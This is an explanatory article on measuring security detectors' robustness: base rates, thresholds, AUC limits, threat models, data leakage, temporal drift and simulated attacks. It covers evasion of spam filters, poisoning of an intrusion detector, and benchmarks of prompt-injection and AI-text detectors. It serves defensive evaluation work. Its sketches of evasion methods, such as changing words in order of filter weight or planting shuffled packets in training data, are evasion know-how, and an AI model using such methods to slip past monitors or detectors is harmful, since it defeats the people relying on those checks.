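# Measuring a Detector's Robustness to a Named Threat Model, and Why Vendor Accuracy Figures Cannot Be Compared

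## Detectors, error rates and threat models

In computer security, a detector is a program that sorts inputs into malicious and benign. The inputs may be files, emails, network connections, essays that a language model may have written, or web pages that may hide instructions meant to hijack an AI system (prompt injection). Most modern detectors are classifiers, which developers train on labelled examples of both kinds and then use to score new inputs. Companies sell detectors as antivirus products, spam filters and AI-text checkers, and researchers publish their own. Both kinds tend to come with one headline number, such as "99% accurate". The meaning of that number depends on the score that triggers an alarm, the mix of inputs in the test, and whether anyone in the test tried to evade the detector.

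### From a score to a verdict

The model's raw output is a score. Google's machine learning teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that assigns each email a number between 0 and 1, where 0.75 means a 75% chance of spam. Someone picks a threshold, and the mail application sends every message that scores above it to the spam folder. The same model makes different mistakes at different thresholds. Google warns against the intuitive choice of 0.5 when only 0.01% of emails are spam, or when losing a legitimate email is worse than letting spam through.

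Suppose an organisation scans one million files a day and one file in 1,000 is malicious. That proportion is the base rate. Suppose also that the detector, at its current threshold, flags 99% of the malicious files and 1% of the benign ones. A day's verdicts then look like this:

| | Malicious files (1,000) | Benign files (999,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 true positives | 9,990 false positives |
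| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 989,010 true negatives |

The usual measures are ratios of these four cells. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so adding more malicious files of the same kind would not change either rate.

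Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Here it is (990 + 989,010) / 1,000,000, which is also 99%. A program that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because it would be right about all 999,000 benign files, but it would stop no malware. Google advises against using accuracy when one class is rare for the same reason.

Accuracy can also hide a large change in how much a detector misses. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a detector of malicious Android apps on two datasets, using the features of an established system called DREBIN. Both datasets had the same 10,000 benign apps from the Google Play store. The 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app markets in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. Accuracy was 99.4% on the first and 98.0% on the second, but the detection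 rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the share of malware that the detector missed more than quadrupled. Accuracy changed little because there were ten benign apps for every malicious one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. In the table there are 10,980 alarms and 990 of them are right, which is about 9%. An analyst who opens a flagged file will usually find nothing wrong with it, even though the detector errs on only 1% of the files in each column. The benign column is 999 times as large, and 1% of a very large number swamps 99% of a small one. With b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate:

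precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

People tend to leave b out when they reason about this informally, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

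Axelsson then applied the formula to a small computer network. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector flags every intrusive record, its false positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces precision to 58%, whereas raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson therefore concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor. He added that operators of power stations and factories stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong half the time, though he knew of no experiments that tested this with security staff.

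The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one input. If Axelsson's detector rates single records, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false alarms a day. If it rates groups of ten records, the same rate produces 100. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, therefore ask designers to state the unit of analysis along with the expected likelihood of an attack. A false positive rate per email is a different quantity from a false positive rate per attachment, and if a published figure omits the unit, readers have to guess the workload.

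Practitioners still make mistakes with this arithmetic, although it has long been known. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for commands used in *Living-off-the-Land* attacks, which misuse legitimate tools already on the victim's machine. Its developers got far more false positives than they expected and only later traced the excess to the base rate. They preferred to keep the false alarms and have analysts sift them, because they considered a missed attack worse. That may be right for a team with enough analysts, but at five minutes an alarm, the 9,990 false positives in the table would take more than 800 hours of work every day. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear understanding of what a "low" false alarm rate is.

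Test sets make the problem easy to miss, because researchers often build them with equal numbers of malicious and benign inputs. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, released a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files along with a malware detector trained on it. Half of the 606,000 test files are malicious. The detector flags 94.48% of those at a false positive rate of 1%, which means that about 99% of its alarms in the test are right. Put the same two rates into the formula with one malicious file in 1,000, and fewer than 9% are. The detector and its threshold are the same in both cases. (Real traffic would probably shift the two rates as well, so even the 9% is a calculation and no forecast.)

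### Operating points and the area under the curve

An operating point is a threshold together with the detection rate and false positive rate it produces. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so each detector has a range of operating points. A detection rate quoted without its false positive rate is therefore nearly meaningless.

For the first version of the EMBER benchmark, Anderson and Roth (2018) trained one malware detector and reported its results at two thresholds. With a false positive rate just under 1%, it caught over 98.2% of the malicious test files. With the threshold at 0.871, the false positive rate was under 0.1% and the detection rate about 93%. On the million files of the earlier example, the stricter setting would miss about 52 more malicious files a day but raise roughly 9,000 fewer false alarms, and precision would rise from 9% to nearly a half. A vendor could truthfully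 advertise either 98% or 93% for the same model. Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively easy, since they counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors already did. Choosing a threshold and checking that its false positive rate holds outside the test are separate problems.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, which makes it a sensible measure of how well a model ranks inputs overall.

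The AUC is weak for security work because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. False positive rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the width of the ROC plot, so a detector's performance there can change the AUC by at most 0.01. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, and performance in that range can change the AUC by at most 0.001.

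Small differences in AUC can therefore correspond to large differences in practice. Anderson and Roth compared their detector with MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and the AUCs were nearly identical at 0.9991 and 0.9982. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, their detector missed about 1.8% of the malware and MalConv missed about 2.7%, roughly 50% more. For the 2024 benchmark, Joyce and colleagues give the AUC of their main detector as 0.9949 in one passage and 0.9969 in another, a discrepancy about twice the gap between the two 2018 models. Arp and colleagues recommend computing the area only up to the highest false positive rate the user could tolerate. This helps, but a single operating point that matches the intended use is easier to interpret.

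### Threat models

All of these measures treat the malicious inputs as a fixed collection. Cárdenas and Baras regard this as the second gap in ordinary evaluation, after the neglect of base rates. Researchers developed the standard methods on material such as a well-known archive of Reuters news stories, which were not written to evade a classifier. Because spammers and intruders do try to evade detection, average performance on past attacks may be a poor guide. The more useful measure is performance against the worst attack that a given kind of attacker could mount.

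Cárdenas and Baras's simplest example of such a guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot alter the attack and chooses only how often to attack, which sets the base rate. The detector is poor, with a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 50%. The operator's best policy is to act on each alarm with probability 80% and otherwise do nothing. This policy is wrong 40% of the time, whatever base rate the attacker picks. That error rate is high, but it holds for every attacker of this kind, and an average on a test set does not provide this guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can also disguise the attack.

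A guarantee needs a threat model, which is a written description of the attacker it covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Suppose a spammer is advertising fake pills. The spammer's goal is to get the advertisement into people's inboxes in a form they can still read and act on. The spammer knows that a filter exists but cannot see its code, its scores or the emails used to train it. The spammer can change any words in the message but has no control over the recipient's mail server. A complete specification would also set an attack budget, a numerical limit on how much the attacker may change or how many attempts they get.

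If the spammer opens an account with the same mail provider, they can send themselves fifty versions of the message and see which ones arrive. This small change creates a different threat model, and a detection rate measured against a spammer who cannot run this test is weak evidence of how well the detector works against one who can.

Carlini and colleagues also insist on a stated threat model because a claim of robustness cannot be properly tested without one. If the permitted attacks are left vague, the developer can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. If every attack is permitted, the claim is false, because an attacker could rewrite the detector itself. Yet of 30 papers from leading security conferences that Arp and colleagues reviewed, more than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate.

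*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the standard terms for attacks at two stages. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained detector already in use gives the wrong verdict, as when a spammer rewords a message. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the detector's training, for instance by slipping misleading examples into the emails from which a spam filter learns. The taxonomy dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms, and poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Some attacks need both stages. The attacker plants a hidden pattern during training and later adds it to the inputs meant to get past the detector.

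Evasion is the main subject for anyone assessing a finished detector, because every attacker controls their own file or message, whereas poisoning requires some influence over the developer's data or code. An outsider can also test a finished product for evasion without knowing how the developer built it.

Robustness here means the detection rate under a named threat model at a fixed false positive rate. Anyone measuring it needs to know what they must specify and do for the figure to be meaningful. Buyers usually have only the vendor's accuracy figure, from a test on undisclosed data at an undisclosed threshold, and need to know what, if anything, they can learn from it.

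## Why accuracy on held-out data does not show robustness

Developers usually test a detector on held-out data, meaning labelled examples they set aside before training, and count how many it gets right. In cross-validation, they repeat this with a different part of the data set aside each time and average the results. The test examples come from the same sources as the training examples, so the result estimates how well the detector will do, on average, on more inputs from those sources. With enough examples, the estimate can be very precise.

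A held-out test weights each weakness by how often it appeared in past data, but an attacker can exploit a rare weakness in every input. Suppose one malicious email in a million contains a phrase that makes a spam filter miss it. A test on 100,000 malicious emails has about a 90% chance of including none of these emails, so the filter could get a perfect result. A spammer who discovers the phrase will put it in every message, and the filter will catch none of them.

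To put this in symbols, let s(x) be the detector's score for a malicious input x, and t the threshold. Let A(x) be the set of versions of x that the attack budget allows, including x itself. Then, over the same collection of malicious inputs:

held-out detection rate: D = Pr[s(x) > t]

robustness: R = Pr[s(x′) > t for every x′ in A(x)]

R cannot be higher than D, because the attacker can always choose to change nothing. But D puts no lower limit on R, so if D is 99%, R could be anything from 0% to 99%.

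### Two filters that tie on every test

Suppose every spam message in a dataset contains the same four telltale words and no legitimate message contains any of them. A filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, subtracts 1.5, and flags the message if the result is above zero. Filter A gives the four words weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Filter B gives them weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1. A spammer who knows the weights starts deleting words, beginning with the one that filter A relies on:

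| Telltale words left | Filter A's score | Filter B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Three | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| One | −1.5 | −0.5 |

On the original data, both filters give every spam message 2.5 and every legitimate message −1.5, so their accuracy, false positive rate, AUC and any other statistic computed from the scores are identical. A larger test set from the same sources would not distinguish them. But with an attack budget of one or two words, filter A's detection rate is 0% and filter B's is 100%. With a budget of three words, both rates are 0%.

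Filter A does better, however, against a spammer who does not know the weights and deletes three of the four words at random. Filter B misses all of these messages, while filter A still catches the quarter in which its one important word survives. Which filter is more robust depends on what the spammer knows and can change, and the held-out scores do not measure that.

Researchers have tried to build detectors whose weights are spread more evenly, like filter B's. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) retrained the Android malware detector DREBIN in this way, because an attacker should then have to change more features of an app. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) measures evenness on a scale from 1/d, where d is the number of features, to 1. Filter A would score 1/4 and filter B would score 1.

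Measuring how evenly a detector's weights are spread requires no attacks, but it is an unreliable guide to robustness. In the same paper's tests on malicious PDF files, one detector was harder to evade than another whose weights were more even. The simulated attacker could only add things to a file, whereas the measure assumes that any change is possible. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) instead simulated attacks while choosing which words a spam filter should use. Spammers then had to change more words to evade the filter, but its accuracy on unaltered email hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have shown almost none of the improvement.

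Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, as both filters do. If the average malicious input is close to the average benign input, any linear classifier with a low error rate must be easy to fool with small changes.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

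Held-out accuracy can overstate performance even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. Malicious and benign examples often come from different sources, and a detector can score well by recognising the source.

In the Android experiment by Arp and colleagues, the detector missed far more malware when the malicious apps came from Google Play, as the benign ones did, instead of from Chinese app markets. The web address play.google.com was among the detector's five strongest signs of a benign app. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, the public archive used in the experiment, come from Google Play, but among apps that at least ten antivirus engines flag, about 70% come from Chinese markets. A researcher who simply draws benign and malicious apps from the archive will therefore get two groups with different origins.

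In a more recent experiment, described in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained DREBIN on benign apps from one group of markets and malware from another. On held-out apps with the same arrangement, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.899. When they swapped the markets in the test, so that the benign apps came from where the malware had come from and vice versa, F1 fell to 0.082. A program that recognised only the market would score 1 on the original test and 0 on the swapped one, and DREBIN's scores were close to those. When both kinds of app came from Google Play in training and testing, F1 was 0.776, which is lower than the original 0.899 but more believable.

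Arp and colleagues also looked for ten such pitfalls in the 30 conference papers they reviewed, and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, and 73% showed some form of data snooping, which means training with information that would not be available in practice. They could confirm shortcuts like the Google Play address in only a fifth of the papers, but many papers included no attempt to explain the detector's decisions, so there was often no way to tell. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the papers, and the 49 who replied agreed with 63% of the findings on average.

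That review is several years old and predates detectors of prompt injection, but research on these detectors has the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts were attempts to get a language model to break its safety rules, and others contained instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. The benign prompts included ordinary chatbot requests and emails from the archive of the company Enron. Fomin's main detector was a simple classifier that took as input the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which are the numbers this language model computes as it processes a prompt.

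In cross-validation the AUC was 0.996. Fomin then trained the classifier on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC over all these tests was 0.912. Across four language models, leaving out whole datasets lowered the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points on a scale of 100.

For a user the difference can be larger than the AUC suggests. The Enron emails are all benign, so every error on them is a false positive. The false positive rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none, though the two tests used different samples of the emails. Results also varied unpredictably between models. On a dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs that was not in the training data, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B, although both had an AUC above 0.99 in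 cross-validation.

The cause is probably again the source of the examples. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier that recognises one of them can infer the label. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations that the main detector read, and 96.6% of the time on a re-encoded version of them.

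This shows that the cue was available, not that the detector depended on it. Deleting the 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Leaving out a dataset may also contribute to the gap by removing the only training examples of some kind of attack. Pooling scores from separately trained classifiers may lower the AUC somewhat too, if their scores are not quite on the same scale. The one-sided datasets do not fully explain the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. Seven standard remedies recovered at most 0.7 points of the gap. Whatever the cause, anyone who used the cross-validation figure to predict performance on a new source of prompts would have been badly wrong.

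Fomin also warns that a small gap would not show robustness. The prompts in a left-out dataset are unfamiliar to the detector, but nobody wrote them to defeat it.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test examples gets into training. The most obvious form is a file that appears in both the training and test sets, but other forms can be much harder to spot.

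In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) studied encrypted traffic between compromised computers and the servers that attackers use to control them. They used 17,577 connections from 62 recordings of real incidents involving Cobalt Strike, a toolkit for running such servers. Connections in the same recording share servers and timing patterns, so if the connections are split at random, the detector can learn to recognise a particular incident and then be tested on the same one. To prevent this, the researchers put each recording entirely in the training set or the test set.

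They then deliberately made a mistake in a routine preparation step that replaces each server's technical fingerprint with its frequency. They computed these frequencies over the whole dataset instead of only the training part, and F1 rose by 0.28. Some fingerprints occur almost exclusively in attack traffic, so their overall frequency partly reveals which traffic is an attack. However, the detectors that use these fingerprints score 0.76 and 0.83 without the mistake, and F1 cannot exceed 1, so the 0.28 must belong to some other configuration or be an error. The mechanism is real either way, and a reader who saw only the final score could not notice it.

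The same data shows how counting by connection can make a test look better than it is. In the dataset, 55.1% of connections are malicious. But many connections run between the same pair of machines and share a label, so there are only 2,132 independent cases, and 4.2% of those are malicious. A program that flags every connection gets an F1 of 0.711, which makes the best detector's 0.878 much less impressive. At a false positive rate of 1%, that detector caught none of the attack traffic, and another detector, with an F1 of 0.859, caught 13.2%.

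Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also simulated an attacker by overwriting features of each malicious connection with values from a random benign one. For a detector that reads traffic statistics such as packet sizes and timing, F1 fell from 0.856 to 0.077. This simulation strongly favors the attacker, since some of the resulting combinations of features may be impossible in a real connection. The same detector's F1 did not fall when the attacker changed only the messages that set up the encrypted connection, which the detector does not read. Detectors that read only those messages had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The ranking of the detectors under attack therefore depended on which features the attacker could change, and their scores on clean data did not predict it.

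Choosing settings on the test data is another kind of leakage. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that some evaluators pick the best version of a model, or its threshold, using data from the same period they report results on. Someone setting the threshold for a detector in use has no access to next month's attacks.

### Testing on later data

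A random split also lets a detector train on samples that are newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split will usually put at least one member of each family into the training data, whereas in real use new families appear after training.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, compared cross-validation with testing on later apps, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. DREBIN's F1 was 0.91 in cross-validation, but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. The F1 of another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended *TESSERACT*, repeated the comparison with five years of apps, and DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.47. Using a more modern model did not solve the problem,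 as the F1 of DeepDrebin, a neural network that reads the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

Kan and colleagues set out three rules for a realistic test. Every training example must be older than every test example. The benign and malicious examples in each test period must both come from that period, since otherwise a detector can separate old apps from new ones by the Android version they were written for. The share of malware in the test must be close to its real-world share.

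These rules help, but a detector's score can still depend on which dataset and years are used. Chow and colleagues compared two Android datasets that both follow the rules and cover the same years, and all five detectors they tried scored consistently higher on one than on the other. On one of the datasets, the detector MalScan had an average F1 of 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. It beat DREBIN in the 2017/2018 pair and lost to it in the other three pairs. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck", and recommend averaging over several periods and reporting the spread.

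The drop in performance on later data also varies a lot between problems. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), the average accuracy of models that sort Android malware into types fell from 74.9% with random splits to 56.4% with time-ordered ones. Kan and colleagues found a less pronounced decline for Windows and PDF malware. For detectors of network intrusions, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that a neural network's detection rate fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%, and a simpler model's fell by half a point. However, the test examples were later connections from the same recorded attacks, so they were not very different from the training data.

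### Testing on someone else's data

Time is only one of the ways in which data can differ. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, a study from the Polytechnic of Porto, trained Windows malware detectors on two public datasets, EMBER and BODMAS. These detectors are static, meaning that they examine a file without running it. The best one on held-out files did as follows elsewhere:

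| Test files | Detection rate at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from EMBER and BODMAS | 97.5% | 0.998 |
| TRITIUM (threats found in real use, 2022) | 96.3% | 0.998 |
| INFERNO (custom tools for simulated attacks) | 86.5% | 0.977 |
| SOREL-20M (a very large general collection) | 35.5% | 0.949 |
| ERMDS (deliberately disguised files, 2022) | 9.4% | 0.550 |

The detector's performance carried over almost perfectly to TRITIUM, whose files are newer than anything in its training data. It did badly on SOREL-20M, whose files date from roughly the same years as the training files, so age cannot be the main reason for that failure. The paper does not isolate the cause. The held-out figure of 97.5% was a good forecast for TRITIUM but a terrible one for SOREL-20M, and a reader could not have known from the figure alone which to expect. The SOREL-20M result is also another case of a respectable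 AUC accompanying a poor detection rate at a usable threshold.

The ERMDS result is the most relevant to robustness. The ERMDS dataset contains programs altered with known disguising techniques, such as packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents. These changes did not target the Porto detector, yet its detection rate fell below 10%. An attacker who did target it could presumably evade it at least as often.

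Vieira and colleagues then added ERMDS to the training data. The detection rate on held-out files barely changed, going from 97.5% to 96.9%, but the rate on SOREL-20M fell from 35.5% to 6.0%.

### What held-out accuracy is good for

A held-out test is still the right place to start, because it can rule out weak detectors with little effort before anyone works on attacking them. R cannot exceed D, so if a detector catches 70% of unaltered malware, it cannot catch more than 70% of the same malware at the same threshold after an attacker has had a chance to alter it.

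Held-out data is also the natural way to estimate the false positive rate, because attackers alter malicious inputs, and people who send ordinary email or install ordinary software are not trying to set off alarms. The benign examples must resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use, and Fomin's Enron result shows how much can go wrong when they do not.

Pendlebury and colleagues did much to discredit cross-validation for malware, but they still recommend it for checking that a model has not merely memorised its training examples, and for estimating performance where the data does not change over time. It can also give a fair idea of how well a detector will recognise known threats. This is useful because malware can stay in circulation for years after it first appears, as industry partners told Chow and colleagues.

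The time-ordered test is the better guide for a detector that will face new inputs. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) asks for one in every study that makes claims about a detector's future performance. Even that test covers only attackers who change their methods without studying the particular detector. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, designed a training method to make Android detectors last longer. Their threat model includes the gradual evolution of malware but explicitly excludes anyone who uses knowledge of the detector to evade it. To measure performance against that second kind of attacker, someone must specify what the attacker can do and then carry out those attacks.

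## Specifying the attacker: goal, knowledge, capability and budget

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) shows how to specify an attacker precisely enough to simulate the attacks. The developer imagines an attacker in advance, works out that attacker's best move, and retests the detector against it. Developers usually wait for new attacks to appear and retrain the detector each time.

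### From goal to strategy

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker does whatever best serves that goal, so these three determine the attack strategy.

An attacker's goal can be classified by the kind of harm it causes. An integrity violation gets malicious inputs past the detector, an availability violation makes the detector block legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information from it, such as a stored fingerprint. Any of these can be targeted, as when a fraudster needs a particular email to reach a particular accountant, or indiscriminate, as when a spammer cares only about the share of messages that get through.

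The attacker's goal determines what to measure. Against the spammer, the tester can fix the false positive rate and count the spam that the filter misses. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to raise the false positive rate, so holding it fixed would hide the damage. Cárdenas and Baras discuss the simpler option of assuming that the attacker wants to make the tester's chosen measure of performance as low as possible. This is pessimistic, since a real spammer wants sales and doesn't care about the filter's error rate for its own sake. But it gives a lower bound on performance, because an attacker with the same powers and a different goal cannot push the figure any lower.

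Knowledge has five items:

- the training data
- the features, which are the properties of an input that the detector reads, such as the words in an email
- the learning algorithm and the type of model it produces
- the trained model's parameters, such as the weight of each word and the threshold
- any feedback from the detector, such as its verdicts on messages that the attacker sends as a test

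Researchers often compress this list into a label. "White-box" usually means the attacker knows everything, but "black-box" has no fixed meaning. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025), a black-box attacker can submit inputs and see the answers but does not know what kind of model produces them. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the black-box attacker knows what type of features the detector reads and also sees its numerical score, which is much more useful than a verdict. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the label "no-box" for an attacker with no knowledge and no direct access. Stating all five items takes a few more lines but removes the ambiguity.

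To specify the attacker's capability, the tester states four things: whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the inputs to the finished detector, whether the attack changes the base rate, how many inputs of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and how far. The last item usually includes the attack budget, and it also covers practical constraints. Malware must still run after the changes, and some features cannot change separately, as when adding a paragraph to an email also makes it longer.

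The strategy puts numbers on all this. It specifies the new base rate, the share of each class that the attacker alters, and the alterations themselves. Biggio and colleagues then describe the data that the detector will meet as a mixture. In slightly simplified notation:

p(x | y) = q · p(x | y, altered) + (1 − q) · p(x | y, unaltered)

Here x stands for the features of an input and y for its class, malicious or legitimate. The left side is the probability that an input of that class has those features. The attacker has altered a share q of the class, which is usually zero for legitimate inputs. The unaltered part follows the same distribution as the original data, so the tester can draw it from an ordinary test set. The altered part seldom has a known formula, so the tester collects attack samples and draws from those. The mixture describes the training data for a poisoning attack and the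 test data for an evasion attack.

The formula also shows why a detector's record in use can look better than its robustness. Suppose a filter catches 95% of ordinary spam but only 10% of spam altered to evade it, and a fifth of all spam is altered. The filter's overall detection rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 95% = 78%, even though 90% of altered messages get through. Robustness is the detection rate with q set to 1 for the malicious class.

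### Eight spam filters and a growing budget

Biggio and colleagues tried the method on a realistic choice between eight spam filters. They used the earliest 20,000 emails in TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They trained the filters on the earlier half of these and tested them on the later half. Every filter adds up weights for the words in a message. Four set the weights with a support vector machine and four with logistic regression, both standard learning algorithms. The four filters in each group consider 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 different words respectively.

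The simulated spammer wants as much spam as possible to get through, and knows the word list, the type of model and every weight. Because the spammer knows the weights, access to the training data or the filter's feedback would add nothing. The spammer can alter every spam message but no legitimate ones. The budget is n_max word changes per message, where each change inserts a word or disguises one, for instance by misspelling it.

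Let x_i be 1 if word i appears in the message and 0 if it does not, and let w_i be the word's weight, which is positive if the word suggests spam. The best altered message x′ is the solution to:

minimise Σ w_i x′_i, subject to Σ |x′_i − x_i| ≤ n_max

This problem is easy to solve because each change moves the score by the absolute value of one weight. The spammer goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, disguising words in the message that suggest spam and inserting missing words that suggest legitimate mail, and stops after n_max changes.

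Biggio and colleagues scored each filter by the area under its curve of detection rate against false positive rate, counting only false positive rates up to 10%. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and multiplying a score by ten gives the average detection rate over that range.

With n_max at zero, the experiment is an ordinary test on held-out data, and all eight filters performed very similarly. Their scores diverged as the budget grew, and logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every budget above zero, so a developer could have had the extra robustness without giving up ordinary accuracy. Every filter's score fell to zero between 30 and 50 changed words, which means that even a threshold that flags 10% of legitimate mail would have caught no spam.

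The word count is a crude budget because it treats all word changes alike. Disguising 40 words may make a message unreadable, while adding 40 harmless words at the bottom of an advertisement does it little harm. The experiment also changes the list of words that the filter reads and never produces an actual email. The ranking of the filters comes from one collection of mail, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that any such result depends on the data.

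### The robustness curve

Plotting robustness, as defined earlier, against the attack budget gives a robustness curve. At a budget of zero, the curve starts at the ordinary detection rate. The false positive rate is the same along the whole curve because the threshold is fixed and the attacker alters no legitimate inputs. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so the true curve never rises. If a measured curve rises, the simulated attacker did not make the best use of the budget.

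The whole curve is more informative than one point on it. In the earlier example of two filters and four telltale words, both curves start at 100%. Filter A's curve falls to zero at one deleted word and filter B's at three, so a test with a budget of three deletions would show no difference between them. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review by Biggio and Roli, calls such a plot a security evaluation curve and recommends drawing it under several assumptions about what the attacker knows.

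A budget can also be measured in units other than words. Biggio and colleagues also tested a system that checks identity by face and fingerprint together, and gave the attacker a budget of one faked trait out of two. Many people in the field believed that such a system was safer than a single check because an impostor would have to fake both traits. The simulated impostor knew whose identity to claim and which traits the system used, but not how it combined them, and got no feedback.

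The experiment used recorded match scores for 517 people. To simulate a fake, the researchers replaced the impostor's score on one trait with the real person's score. This assumes a perfect copy, which they concede may be too pessimistic. At a threshold where the system accepted 90% of genuine users, it accepted 0.1% of impostors without a fake, 10% with a faked face and about 70% with a faked fingerprint. If an impostor counts as a malicious input, the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 90% with the faked face and to about 30% with the faked fingerprint, all at a false positive rate of 10%. The system's designers would have learned that a good fake of one trait is often enough to get an impostor accepted.

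Their last experiment applied the method to poisoning. The detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags packets that differ from it. Its only input is how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet. The attacker knows this and plants packets in the detector's training traffic. Shuffling the bytes of an intrusion produces a harmless packet with the same byte counts, so the detector learns to classify the real intrusion as normal.

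Biggio and colleagues trained two versions of the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets and tested both on 20,000 packets from the next day plus 205 malicious ones. The versions differed in one setting, which controls how tightly the model fits around each training example. Without poisoning, the tight version was slightly better. Once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 packets, it was already worse than the loose version, and it kept getting worse as the planted share grew. The loose version hardly changed until that share passed 30%. A developer who considered 1% poisoning possible should therefore choose the loose version, even though it is slightly less accurate without poisoning.

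### A curve for AI-written text

Researchers have since drawn similar curves for detectors of AI-written text, where the natural budget is the share of the text that someone has edited. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) tested seven detectors that judge a text by how predictable its tokens (words or pieces of words) are to a language model. They had three language models write continuations of news articles, stories and encyclopedia passages, then replaced between 5% and 50% of each continuation with human writing. They set each detector's threshold on separate human texts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%.

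The table below gives the results for five of the detectors, averaged over the nine combinations of model and type of text. The last column is for a modified version of each detector.

| Detector | Detection rate, unedited | 20% replaced at random places | 20% replaced, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 92.0% | 58.8% | 85.7% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| LRR | 71.2% | 22.3% | 48.5% |
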